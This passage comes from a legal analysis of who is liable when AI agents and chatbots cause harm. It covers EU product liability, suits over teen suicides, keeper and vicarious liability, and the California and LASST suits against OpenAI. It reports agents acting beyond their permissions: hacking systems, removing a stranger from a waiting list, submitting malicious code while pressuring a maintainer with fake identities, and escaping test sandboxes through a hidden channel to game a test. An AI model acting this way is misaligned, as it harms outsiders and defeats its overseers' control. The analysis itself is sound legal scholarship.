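- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used exclusively for professional purposes;
- destruction or corruption of data that the victim does not use professionally.

Only human beings can claim. They can recover losses that result from the listed types of damage, including non-financial losses where national law compensates them. According to the preamble, pure economic loss, privacy infringements and discrimination do not trigger liability by themselves, so someone who is humiliated but not made ill by a false accusation has no claim under the directive either. The family with the deleted photographs recovers nothing if it can restore them from a backup for free. The new directive drops the 500-euro threshold that used to exclude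 small claims for property damage.

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Germany's cabinet approved a bill in December 2025, and EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, lists national measures as governments report them. If a state misses the deadline, victims cannot enforce the directive itself against a private company, under the Court of Justice's ruling in *Faccini Dori* (1994). National judges must still read existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and a victim who loses anyway may be able to sue the state.

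The directive does not bind Britain, where strict product liability probably covers AI only when it is built into physical goods. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 counts electricity as a product, but Clyde & Co report that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce did not accept that software counts as electricity just because electrical processes convey its output.

### Is a chatbot a product?

Courts on both sides of the Atlantic have refused to treat information as a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people picked mushrooms with the help of an encyclopedia and became so ill that they needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit held that the publisher was not strictly liable for the ideas in the book. The EU's Court of Justice ruled similarly in 2021 on an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to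 five minutes. Chatbot makers argue that their chatbots' answers are more like the encyclopedia's contents than like a physical product.

The first important American ruling concerned Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old who died by suicide in 2024 after becoming attached to characters on the Character.AI app. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker and Google. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway granted the defendants' motions to dismiss in part but allowed the product claims to continue (US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, 2025). She held that the app was a product for claims arising from defects in it "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*.

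This distinction is easy to apply to a missing age check but much harder to apply to what the characters wrote. Conway accepted that the conversations allegedly hurt the boy, and reasoned that they were possible only because of the alleged design defects. One could say the same of almost any harmful sentence a model produces, so reading this reasoning broadly would leave little of the exclusion for ideas.

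The ruling also kept Google in the case. Google employees had worried in 2021 that people might read too much meaning into a language model's text, and Conway thought one could infer from this that Google knew Character Technologies was distributing a defective product. Eric Goldman objects that a court at this stage cannot consider how Google later responded to those worries (Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*).

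Neither question reached a jury. In January 2026 the parties agreed to settle and the court dismissed the suit, giving them 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). The companies also agreed in principle to settle other families' claims (Nolan, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, 2026).

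Matthew and Maria Raine have since brought the argument against OpenAI, which they sued over the death of their 16-year-old son Adam. Their *First Amended Complaint* lists strict liability claims for design and for failure to warn ahead of negligence. OpenAI answered in November 2025 that Adam's misuse of ChatGPT had caused his actions, according to Kang's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide* (2025). In February 2026 a San Francisco court put twelve such cases under common management, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) includes the Raines' suit.

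Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents families, announced three new suits on 16 October, one over the death of a 15-year-old. Another couple allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure drug that was keeping their daughter alive (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*).

Two disputes come closer to the café owner's position, because someone other than the user was harmed. In the first, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. A state case concerns whether ChatGPT contributed to her death, and a federal case concerns whether it contributed to his. In April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause the federal case (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026)). In the second dispute, over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI asked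 a federal court in October 2026 to dismiss three suits, arguing that a chatbot is not liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

An agent should be easier to call a product than a chatbot. A mushroom guide or a chatbot causes harm when a reader acts on its words, whereas an agent that deletes a file does the damage itself. The objection that ideas are not products therefore doesn't apply to the deletion, and no reader or killer acts between the software and the victim to complicate causation. The objection applies again when the agent publishes something.

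### Florida's complaint and the AI LEAD Act

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. Counts seven and eight of the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) allege strict liability for defective design and for failure to warn. Four of the remaining eight counts use the state's consumer protection statute, and the other four allege negligence, gross negligence, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. Florida wants damages, injunctions and civil penalties of up to 10,000 dollars for each wilful violation.

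Florida pleads every available test in its design count. It alleges that ordinary consumers would not expect a chatbot to volunteer suggestions about self-harm or violence, that ChatGPT's dangers outweigh its benefits, and that OpenAI could have adopted safer alternatives. The allegation about alternatives is weak. One proposed alternative is the same chatbot without its harmful features, which describes the result Florida wants but not how to achieve it. Another is to have listened to OpenAI's own safety scientists, which criticizes the company's conduct. After *Aubin*, Florida may not need an alternative design, so this weakness could matter less there than elsewhere. The attorney general also has to explain how the state can collect for injuries suffered by individual residents.

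Three of the consumer protection counts refer to "the services of their ChatGPT product". The consumer statute covers both goods and services, so the phrase doesn't weaken those counts, but OpenAI could quote it against the strict liability counts. Herbosch finds the argument that AI is a service most convincing when the maker runs the system itself and charges for its output, which describes ChatGPT well. He still expects American courts to classify agents as products.

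A federal judge sent Florida's suit against OpenAI back to state court in September 2026, holding that state consumer claims do not become federal just because they rest on a breach of federal law (Mealey's, *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court*, 2026). Florida then asked for a temporary halt to OpenAI's development of new models (Kveglis, *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*, 2026).

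Congress could settle by statute whether AI systems are products. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products and create a federal claim for defective design, inadequate warnings and breach of express warranty, which individuals and attorneys general could bring. Its definition of harm is much wider than Europe's and includes financial and reputational injury. The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee, and Congress has not passed it.

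### Do agents need their own rules?

In *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, Herbosch (2025) argues that agents resemble traditional products more than people assume. Like a car maker, the developer can usually prevent harm more cheaply than anyone else, because it chooses the training data, the safeguards and the amount of testing. Herbosch would hold users responsible for what they do to the extent that they understand the risk. Where the cause of harm is hard to trace, he would borrow the "loss of chance" rule from medical cases, which multiplies the victim's loss by the probability that the defendant's fault caused it. If a missing safeguard would have stopped 40 per cent of break-ins, a café owner who lost 12,000 euros in one would receive 4,800, whereas the ordinary rule would give her nothing.

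He thinks existing law is inadequate. Most bad outputs count as design defects, so the victim has to argue about reasonableness again. He proposes treating poor training data like a bad component, as a manufacturing defect for which the developer is strictly liable. Where AI brings wide public benefits that its developer can't charge for, he would spread part of the cost through compulsory insurance or subsidies.

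A defect is hard to define in a system meant to improvise. A bottle that explodes has departed from its design, but no design specifies how an agent should win bookings. Herbosch accepts that bad training data accounts for only some cases. An agent that breaks into a computer may have learned to be very persistent from excellent data.

One answer is to treat the developer's own rules as the intended design. The Florida complaint notes that OpenAI publishes "Model Specifications" for its products. If a developer's document says that an agent must not enter systems without permission, an agent that does so has literally departed from its intended design. The developer would reply that a manufacturing defect makes one item worse than the rest, whereas every copy of its agent has the same weights and the same small chance of misbehaving. The infected blood case partly answers this, because the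 court treated the infected bags as substandard even though every bag carried the same risk before anyone used it. But this rule would give developers a reason to publish vaguer specifications.

Herbosch also limits his argument to systems that perform "specific, targeted tasks", mainly diagnostic tools and self-driving cars. These tasks have an accepted standard of success, such as whether the tool was right about a tumour. He accepts that the law may have to look more closely at the agent's own behaviour as capabilities grow. General-purpose agents probably already require this. The European preamble deals with the problem more directly by leaving the risk of unexpected behaviour with the manufacturer, though only for the few kinds of damage covered.

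Product liability may not cover an agent that its maker never put on the market. American strict liability applies to businesses that sell or otherwise distribute products, and the European directive exempts a manufacturer that shows it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. A laboratory testing an unreleased model has not supplied it to anyone. The best authority for the victim is *Veedfald* (2001), in which a Danish hospital made a fluid for flushing a donor kidney, and a defect in the fluid ruined the organ. The Court of Justice held that the hospital had put the fluid into circulation by using it to treat a patient, although the fluid never left the hospital's control. Unlike that patient, however, the victim of an escaped agent was not receiving a service from its maker.

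### The café owner's product claims

If a known rival ran the agent, the owner could sue the agent's developer in Europe without proving carelessness, as long as the agent reached the market after 9 December. If her café is a company, it cannot claim. If she trades in her own name, she still cannot claim for the bookings, because they are professional data, or for the income lost with them. She can claim for the posts only if they make her ill.

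Her claim would be stronger if the agent had also destroyed her laptop. The directive excludes property used exclusively for work, so it would cover a laptop she also uses at home. Compensation extends to financial losses that result from covered damage, and she could argue that these include some of her lost income. If that argument succeeded, she might recover thousands of euros for losing the booking records with the laptop, but nothing if the agent deleted only the records.

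In the United States a bystander can bring a product liability claim, and California's AB 316 bars the developer from arguing in its defense that the agent acted on its own. Her lawyer would argue that the agent should have been designed to ask before logging in to someone else's system. The developer would point to its warnings and to the manager who ignored them. Even if she won that argument, product liability does not compensate purely economic loss, so she would again have to persuade the court that deleting her records damaged her property. Her claim over the accusation would face Conway's exclusion of ideas and expressions, and a court would probably leave her to sue for defamation. The AI LEAD Act would cover both losses if Congress passed it.

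A product claim is most useful to an injured person when the agent's operator is anonymous, because she needs to identify only the agent and its maker. It is least useful when the agent escaped from a laboratory's test. The laboratory has the money to pay her but has not put a product on the market, so she must prove that it was negligent or find a rule that makes it strictly liable for keeping the agent.

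## Can the owner or user of an agent be liable without fault?

The café owner's property claims depended on what she owned, but many legal systems also make the owner or keeper of certain things liable for the harm those things do. The victim of an escaped tiger, for example, does not need to show that its keeper left the cage open. These rules are older than software, so the victim of an AI agent has to argue that the agent resembles something they already cover, such as a tiger, a car or an employee.

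### What owners have had to answer for

Roman law treated enslaved people as property. When one of them stole or broke something, the victim sued the owner, who could pay the penalty or hand over the wrongdoer. Lawyers call this noxal liability, and a similar action covered harm done by four-footed animals. The owner was liable without fault, but he could limit his loss to the value of what he gave up. If he had known of the wrong and could have stopped it, he had to pay in full. The victim sued whoever owned the slave when the case began, even if that owner had bought the slave after the theft.

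Surrender would be worth little to the victim of an agent. The rival café's manager could give up a subscription that costs perhaps 20 euros a month and open another the same afternoon, because the developer can run any number of identical copies. The exception for owners who knew is more useful, since an operator who has watched his agent break in before can't escape full liability by surrendering it.

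Until 1846, when an object killed somebody in England, the Crown could claim the object or the value that the inquest jury put on it. This claim, called a deodand, applied only to deaths, and the victim's family had no right to the money. Like a modern action against a ship, it was a claim against the object itself. The sum was small when the object was a cart, but in 1841 a jury set a deodand of 1,000 pounds after a railway accident at Sonning killed nine people. Parliament abolished the deodand five years later, and in the same year it gave bereaved families a claim for damages, but only if somebody had been at fault.

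The law still imposes liability without fault for animals. Under England's Animals Act 1971, the keeper of a dangerous species is strictly liable for the harm it does. The keeper of an ordinary animal is strictly liable only if the harm was likely, or likely to be severe, because of a characteristic that the keeper knew about and that is unusual in the species or appears only in particular circumstances. Solicitors Journal reports that some commentators would treat a predictable AI tool like a domesticated animal and a highly autonomous agent with broad permissions like something more dangerous. But animal law classifies by species, and the same AI model can be fairly harmless when it can only read files and dangerous when it can log in, spend and post.

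The rule for ordinary animals may fit better. In *Mirvahedy v Henley* (2003), horses took fright, broke out of a properly fenced field and collided with a car. The House of Lords held the keepers liable by three votes to two, because horses bolt when frightened and the keepers knew it. An agent that behaves well until something blocks its task, and then looks for a way around, has a similar characteristic.

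Article 1242 of the French Civil Code sets a general rule that a person is liable for damage done by things in his keeping. Since a 1930 case about a lorry that ran over a girl, the keeper cannot escape liability by proving that he was careful, only by proving an external cause that he could neither foresee nor avoid. The keeper is whoever has the use, direction and control of the thing, so the owner of a stolen car is not liable for the thief's accident. After an oxygen cylinder exploded during delivery, France's highest civil court held in 1956 that an owner who entrusts a thing to someone else remains liable unless that person also received the power to prevent the harm. French lawyers have since distinguished the keeper of a thing's structure from the keeper of its behaviour. On that view, the developer of a hosted agent could remain the keeper of the model while the user is the keeper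 of the agent's day-to-day behaviour. Scholars disagree about whether software is a "thing" under the article.

Germany makes the keeper of a motor vehicle liable if its operation kills or injures someone or damages property. The keeper is the person who runs the vehicle on his own account and decides how to use it, and only force majeure excuses him. If someone takes the car without permission, that person is liable instead, unless the keeper carelessly made it possible. The law caps the keeper's liability at 5 million euros for personal injury and 1 million for property damage, and doubles both caps when an automated driving function caused the accident. This is a useful precedent because the legislature did not have to decide whether the computer or the human was at fault.

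The common law imposes strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities. This rule began with *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), in which a mill owner's reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine. American law now applies it to uncommon activities that create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. Ordinary use of agents is a weak candidate because it becomes more common every month. A laboratory test in which a model attacks computers is a stronger candidate, though the harm if the model escapes is usually financial, not physical.

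Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that he does not expect judges to hold AI makers strictly liable under current law, at least where the judges think the technology benefits society. Older American doctrine supports him because it treats an activity's value to the community as one factor courts should weigh. The argument is not available in Australia because the High Court absorbed the *Rylands* rule into negligence in 1994.

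| Rule | Who is liable | For what harm | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roman noxal liability | The owner at the time of the lawsuit | Wrongs by slaves and children; harm by animals | Hand over the wrongdoer |
| English deodand (to 1846) | The object's owner | Death, with the money going to the Crown | None, but the object's value was the limit |
| English animal law | The keeper | Injury and property damage | An ordinary animal with no known dangerous trait |
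| French law on things | Whoever has use, direction and control | Any loss, including financial loss | An unforeseeable and unavoidable external cause |
| German vehicle law | The keeper | Injury and property damage, up to a cap | Force majeure, or use without permission |
| American law on dangerous activities | Whoever carries on the activity | Physical harm | The activity is common, or care makes it safe enough |

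### Treating the agent as an employee

An employer is vicariously liable for a wrong that an employee commits in the course of the job, however carefully the employer hired and supervised him. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce concludes that this rule doesn't apply to AI agents in English law, because an agent is not a legal person. Mishcon de Reya explain that vicarious liability passes on a liability the wrongdoer already has, and an agent can't have one. The rival café might still be liable for an employee who carelessly deployed the agent, but if every human was careful, there is no liability to pass on.

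Under Germany's civil code, an employer's liability does not depend on the helper's fault in the same way. The employer is liable if a helper unlawfully causes damage, unless the employer proves that he chose and supervised the helper carefully. If a court extended this rule to software by analogy, the operator would have to prove that it had been careful. This would help victims who have no evidence about the operator's care, but an operator who had been careful could still avoid liability.

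The final version of the Taskforce's statement adds a way round the obstacle for some victims. A few duties are non-delegable, meaning that a person who gives the work to someone else remains responsible for the result. Employers have such a duty to provide a safe system of work, and hospitals have one to treat their patients safely. According to Mishcon de Reya, whoever owes such a duty is likely to be liable when an AI causes the harm the duty was meant to prevent, even if using the AI was not negligent. Mills & Reeve describe the Taskforce's example of a patient harmed by a defect in a diagnostic tool used by a National Health Service trust. The patient can sue the trust, which cannot avoid liability by blaming the developer but can seek a contribution from the developer afterwards.

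This does not help a stranger. In *Woodland v Essex* (2013), a case about a pupil who suffered a brain injury in a school swimming lesson, the Supreme Court tied these duties mainly to people who are vulnerable or dependent and already in the defendant's care, and the café owner is in nobody's care. English courts have also recognised a non-delegable duty for exceptionally dangerous work. In *Honeywill and Stein v Larkin* (1934), a firm was liable when photographers it had hired set fire to a cinema curtain with magnesium flash powder. But in 2008 the Court of Appeal confined that rule to work that remains exceptionally dangerous whatever precautions people take.

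*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a dispute over a chatbot's advice on bereavement fares, is the decision people cite most often for the idea that a company is responsible for its AI. The tribunal in British Columbia found negligent misrepresentation because Jake Moffatt had relied on the chatbot and the airline had not taken reasonable care to make sure it was accurate. The tribunal paraphrased the airline as arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, called this "a remarkable submission", and replied that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website.

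The *Moffatt* ruling is narrower than its reputation. The tribunal found fault, so it did not decide that a company is strictly or vicariously liable for software. Moffatt was a customer who relied on what he read, whereas the café owner had no dealings with the agent's operator. The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions do not bind courts. The chatbot did nothing more than give wrong information. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified* reports that the Taskforce reached a similar conclusion about false information from chatbots, and *Moffatt* probably cannot safely be extended beyond such cases.

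### Schemes designed for agents

In *Three Liability Regimes for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Anna Beckers and Gunther Teubner propose separate regimes for three different risks. When a software agent makes its own decisions on someone's behalf, that person would be vicariously liable for it. Since there is no human wrongdoer, the software would have a limited legal status for this purpose only, and its conduct would be judged by an objective standard. When people and software work together so closely that their contributions can't be separated, the enterprise would be liable as a whole, with the cost divided among the businesses behind it. When many systems interact and nobody can identify which one caused the harm, as might happen if trading programs set off a crash, an industry-financed fund would compensate the victims.

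The scheme is attractive because it covers harm that no single system caused. Its weak point is deciding which regime applies. A victim might not know whether one agent or many harmed her, and each defendant would argue for the regime that makes someone else pay.

Yao sorts cases by the relationship between the person and the agent at the moment of harm, and uses the agent's log to identify it. In "pure tool use", the person controls each step and ordinary product law applies. In "collaborative planning", the person either follows the AI's advice or sets a goal and lets the agent choose the means. In "autonomous drift", the agent has switched to a goal that nobody gave it. A court would ask whether a human had set an overall goal, whether a chain of subgoals connects that goal to the harmful step, whether the step was within the agent's permissions, and whether it was high-risk and taken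 without confirmation.

Yao compares an agent that drifts to an employee who goes off on a "frolic" of his own, for which the employer is not liable. In that case the user is not liable, but the developer is strictly liable for having designed an agent that could drift. When the agent pursues the user's goal but chooses bad means, Yao compares it to an independent contractor, whose client is usually not liable either. The developer, or whoever deployed the agent, may then be liable for giving it too much freedom.

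By contrast, Lior argues that an AI agent has "no frolics to engage in" because it exists only to carry out functions that people gave it. She would apply vicarious liability even though the agent is not a legal person. The principal is, in her view, whoever can most affect the agent's conduct, often the developer at first and the operator later. If several people fit that description, each would be liable for the whole loss.

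An employer is not liable for an employee's frolic because the victim can still sue the employee, but a victim cannot sue an AI agent. Yao would make the developer liable instead, but American law on defective design mostly applies a reasonableness standard, so liability would be less strict than Yao suggests. The contractor analogy also rewards vague instructions, because a user who specifies less is liable for less. Yao limits this by reducing the protection of users who knowingly loosen the controls. Lior avoids the problem, but her claim that people have coded an agent's purposes in advance describes a trained general-purpose model poorly. Her joint liability still seems the better rule for victims, because they should not have to settle a question of planning theory to find out whom to sue.

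*Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), from Singapore's infocomm regulator, IMDA, tests the options for liability on an invented case. It records discussions among more than 20 lawyers and other specialists, including employees of OpenAI, Google and Meta. Alice asks her agent to sign her up for a popular class that opens at midnight. The agent needs a document held by a cloud provider whose service is down, so it hacks the provider, although Alice has told it to ask before any high-impact action. In its written reasoning, the agent notes that she is asleep and the class may fill up. The hack costs the provider money and exposes other customers' data, which identity thieves then use.

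The group thought everyone involved might have taken reasonable care, which would leave the provider and its customers without a negligence claim. Some members found the reservoir in *Rylands* a useful comparison, while others did not want to call agents dangerous things. Under one version of strict liability, victims could sue any company in a defined group, and the companies would then divide the cost among themselves, perhaps with one paying first. The group also considered caps, restricting strict liability to consumer products, and limiting it by the number of "hops", or steps, from the agent to the victim. A one-hop rule would probably compensate the provider but not the customers whose identities thieves stole.

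Under strict liability, careful and careless companies both pay after an accident, but the careful ones have fewer accidents, so the members' objection that it would treat them alike is only half true. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), by the economist Steven Shavell, points out that strict liability also affects how much of a risky activity people do, which negligence misses. Suppose an operator earns 1 euro from each task his agent performs, and even with every reasonable precaution, one task in 10,000 causes somebody else a loss of 12,000 euros. The expected loss is 1.20 euros a task. If he takes those precautions, he pays none of it under negligence and runs as many tasks as he can, whereas under strict liability he stops or waits for a safer agent.

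The group's other worry, that liability could be open-ended, is harder to answer and probably explains why proposals for strict liability tend to include caps. In October 2020 the European Parliament asked for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI, capped at 2 million euros for death or injury and 1 million for other losses. Its definition of operators covered both those who use and benefit from a system and those who supply its data and continuing technical support. The European Commission did not adopt this rule in its 2022 proposal.

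### The fitness class

The Australian booking incident of August 2026 looks much like Singapore's example from three months earlier. According to AUSCERT (2026), an Australian cyber security organisation, the user was a technology professional who ran an agent on the OpenClaw platform, powered by Anthropic's Claude. The agent removed another member from the waiting list and described this as part of testing its capabilities.

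Axios reports that he told the agent to move him up the list, while AUSCERT reports that he asked whether it could improve his position. This difference might matter a great deal in a negligence claim, since someone who asks a question has less reason to expect the agent to act, but it hardly matters under a keeper rule.

The user is the most obvious keeper. He ran the agent for his own benefit, chose the goal and could stop it. He could also have made it ask before it changed anything, and ASD advises keeping a human in the loop for this kind of dealing with third parties. Under the French test of 1956, however, his lawyer could argue that he never received the power to prevent the harm, because he did not train the model and had no reason to know of the flaw in the gym's system. Anthropic would reply that it did not choose the platform, the permissions or the task. Under Yao's questions,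 this would probably be a case of bad means to the user's own goal, since removing a rival from a waiting list helps him move up it. If the agent really was testing its capabilities for its own sake, it would be drift, but an agent's account of its reasons is weak evidence. In either case, Yao would look first to the companies.

Strict liability would relieve the stranger who lost her place on the waiting list of proving fault, but she must still have suffered a loss that the law compensates. The German vehicle rule would give her nothing for the lost place, while a French court might award a token sum for the disappointment. The gym could claim the cost of finding and fixing the flaw, though the operator would argue that the gym should have fixed it earlier.

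### The British test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran one hacking exercise 122 times with seven models in July 2026. In ten runs, an agent acted against real people and organisations without permission, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine such runs among the 43 with Mythos 5. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used invented identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

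If the maintainer had accepted the code and it had damaged people's computers, AISI would be a better candidate for the agent's keeper than Anthropic, which built the model. AISI set the task, gave the agent internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. It also had the power to stop everything, and did so within an hour of the first alert on 28 July. The unsanctioned behaviour had begun on 25 July, but no one was watching the runs live. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to treat the task as impossible within the rules. AISI (2026) now accepts that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected, which is close to what a keeper rule would require.

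The case against Anthropic rests on the structure of the model. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the situation in simulations for AISI. The model often attacked even when it said, if asked directly, that doing so would harm real people. AISI's settings did not create that tendency. A French court might therefore treat Anthropic as keeper of the structure and AISI as keeper of the behaviour. But AISI tests models to find dangerous tendencies, so it could hardly claim that this one was a complete surprise. Nor would its research purpose stop it being a keeper, just as someone who takes in a wild animal to study it is still the animal's keeper.

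English law has no such rule for software. *Rylands* would not help, because it protects people with an interest in land against things that escape from a neighbour's land. AISI also stresses that the model did not break out of its test environment, since the internet connection was deliberate. A victim would have to plead negligence, and the lack of live monitoring would be the best evidence. AISI is part of a government department, so the defendant would be the Crown, which people have been able to sue in tort since 1947. The Crown can also be liable for breaching the duties that come with owning or controlling property. If Parliament or the courts ever created a keeper's duty for agents, it would probably apply to government laboratories too.

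### The café owner and the keeper

If the rival café's manager ran the agent, a French-style keeper rule would help the café owner more than any other rule considered so far. She would not need the agent's log or proof that he was careless, and French law can compensate her for the 12,000 euros of income she lost even if nobody damaged her property. Under a German-style rule, she would have to show that deleting the bookings counted as property damage.

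Neither would help much against the false conviction. Since 2000, France's highest court has refused to let defamation victims use the Civil Code's general liability rule in place of the press statute, and it would probably treat the rule on things the same way.

A laboratory whose own agent escaped could not blame another keeper, because it is developer, operator and user at once. When the operator is anonymous, a keeper exists but the owner can't name him. Under the Animals Act, a person who gives up an animal remains its keeper until somebody else becomes one, and that rule is worth copying for agents still running with nobody in charge. It would work against an operator who walked away but less well against one who has died, although heirs who knowingly go on paying the hosting fees might become keepers.

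## What do the lawsuits over OpenAI's escaped agents ask for?

A keeper rule like France's would make the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face a fairly simple case, because OpenAI built the agents, ran them and set their task. American law has no such rule for software, so the first two plaintiffs to sue over the intrusion used other laws. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York non-profit, sued OpenAI on 29 September, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued on 16 November. Neither suit seeks damages for Hugging Face or anyone else whose systems the agents entered.

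### The facts the plaintiffs rely on

OpenAI was testing how well its experimental models could hack, without the filters that normally stop its models from attempting dangerous cyber activity. The agents were supposed to stay inside a sealed test environment. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST alleges that agents had reached the internet by 26 May and took over an internal software tool on 26 June. OpenAI took the tool offline on 5 July and resumed testing two days later. On 10 and 11 July agents got into Hugging Face.

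LASST says that about 1,200 agents communicated through a hidden channel and that about 700 joined the attack. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* that they were apparently trying to get data that would help them score better in the test. California Attorney General Bonta alleges in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that the attack lasted roughly two and a half days.

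Hugging Face detected the intrusion and knew an autonomous system was behind it, but not which model powered it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Hugging Face was therefore in case C, with an anonymous operator, until OpenAI came forward on 21 July, which put it in case A. OpenAI says it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

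In its complaint, California also lists earlier incidents at the software repository RubyGems, a German website and the Wikimedia Foundation, and alleges that agents took data from Australian government sites, according to *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026). Some agents accessed employees' names, birth dates and addresses. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta alleges that the company refused to give details of all these incidents, so it is unclear how many of them affected outsiders.

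Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety-testing company Apollo Research, told Fortune (2026) that no human was in the loop and that nobody intended the harm. The harm therefore has no clear human author, but the facts are unusually well documented. LASST draws much of its account from reports that OpenAI and the research non-profit METR published on 26 August. Ramakrishnan's worry that tort liability punishes laboratories for disclosing their own failures applies here, though OpenAI probably could not have kept this incident secret.

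### A hacking claim by someone who was not hacked

LASST doesn't claim that the agents accessed its computers, so it can't sue directly under California's access statute, the CDAFA. It sued instead under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A plaintiff can base an "unlawful" claim on a violation of another statute, even one that gives that plaintiff no right to sue. In *Stop Youth Addiction v. Lucky Stores* (1998), for example, the California Supreme Court let a company with no other connection to the matter sue over cigarette sales to minors. LASST alleges that OpenAI's business practice was unlawful because it violated the CDAFA.

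The borrowed statute still requires knowledge. LASST alleges that the agents "knowingly" entered Hugging Face's systems, and that employees or officers caused this "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). METR's report gives the allegation about the agents some support, since it found agents reasoning that their conduct was "out of scope and unethical". But a court would have to treat a machine's written reasoning as its owner's knowledge, and the Delaware judge in *Starbuck* declined to do something similar for defamation. AB 316 stops OpenAI from blaming the agents' autonomy, but it does not establish the knowledge that the borrowed statute requires.

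The allegation about the employees is more conventional. The US Supreme Court said in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, that a wilfully blind person believes a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoids confirming it. LASST's best evidence is probably the two days in July. If staff knew why they had taken the tool offline but restarted the tests without checking that they had fixed the problem, a jury might call that wilful blindness. If they thought they had fixed it, they were careless at most. Bonta's complaint is a little awkward for LASST because he alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" the signs. Ignoring them might be enough for the access statute, but missing them is only negligence.

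OpenAI can't use the argument that won Perplexity its appeal, because these agents ran in OpenAI's own research environment, not on a user's computer. California's courts also don't have to follow the Ninth Circuit's reading of the California statute, which covers a person who "causes" access as well as one who gains it.

If the knowledge allegation fails, LASST can fall back on its argument that OpenAI unfairly makes other people bear the consequences of its unsafe decisions. It cites a letter in which OpenAI and other technology leaders urged organisations to make cyber defence a priority. California's courts disagree about how to define unfairness. One common test, which resembles the Hand formula, weighs a practice's harm against its usefulness and doesn't depend on what anyone knew.

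### Why LASST had to lose something

Before 2004 anybody could sue under the Unfair Competition Law on behalf of the public. Some lawyers abused this by suing thousands of small businesses, such as car repair shops, over technical violations and offering to settle. California's voters responded with Proposition 64, which requires a private plaintiff to have suffered an injury and "lost money or property" because of the unfair practice. Public prosecutors, including the attorney general, don't have to show a loss of their own.

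LASST claims staff time as its loss. Its complaint, as Bot Mutiny reports it, says that employees gave three briefings and spent dozens of hours explaining the incident to officials, campaigners and ordinary people instead of working on other projects. This argument would have been weak before *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), in which the California Supreme Court let a doctors' association sue an insurer because the association's staff had spent 200 to 250 hours responding to the insurer's policy. The court required the organisation to have a genuine existing mission that the practice threatened, and time spent preparing the lawsuit doesn't count.

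OpenAI can argue that LASST lost nothing, because an AI safety group briefs people about AI accidents anyway. The doctors' association met a similar objection by showing that its staff would otherwise have worked on something else, and LASST will need similar evidence. The small number of hours shouldn't matter, because a trifling economic loss is enough under *Kwikset v. Superior Court* (2011). The court will probably rule on this point before anything about AI, and if LASST lost, the rest of the case would go undecided.

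The Unfair Competition Law also limits what LASST can win. A private plaintiff can get an injunction and restitution, which returns what the defendant took from the plaintiff. The California Supreme Court held in *Bank of the West v. Superior Court* (1992) that the law does not allow damages. OpenAI took nothing from LASST, so LASST asks for injunctions and its legal fees.

The main injunction would forbid OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" other people's computers without authorisation, whether directly or through its agents. This order would not have covered the July attack if nobody at OpenAI knew about it while it was happening. LASST also wants an order against "knowingly employing an unfair business practice that threatens serious harm", which is vaguer but could reach the way OpenAI runs its tests. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told Axios that he hopes an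 injunction will push the whole industry to change how it develops models.

### Why Hugging Face is not a plaintiff

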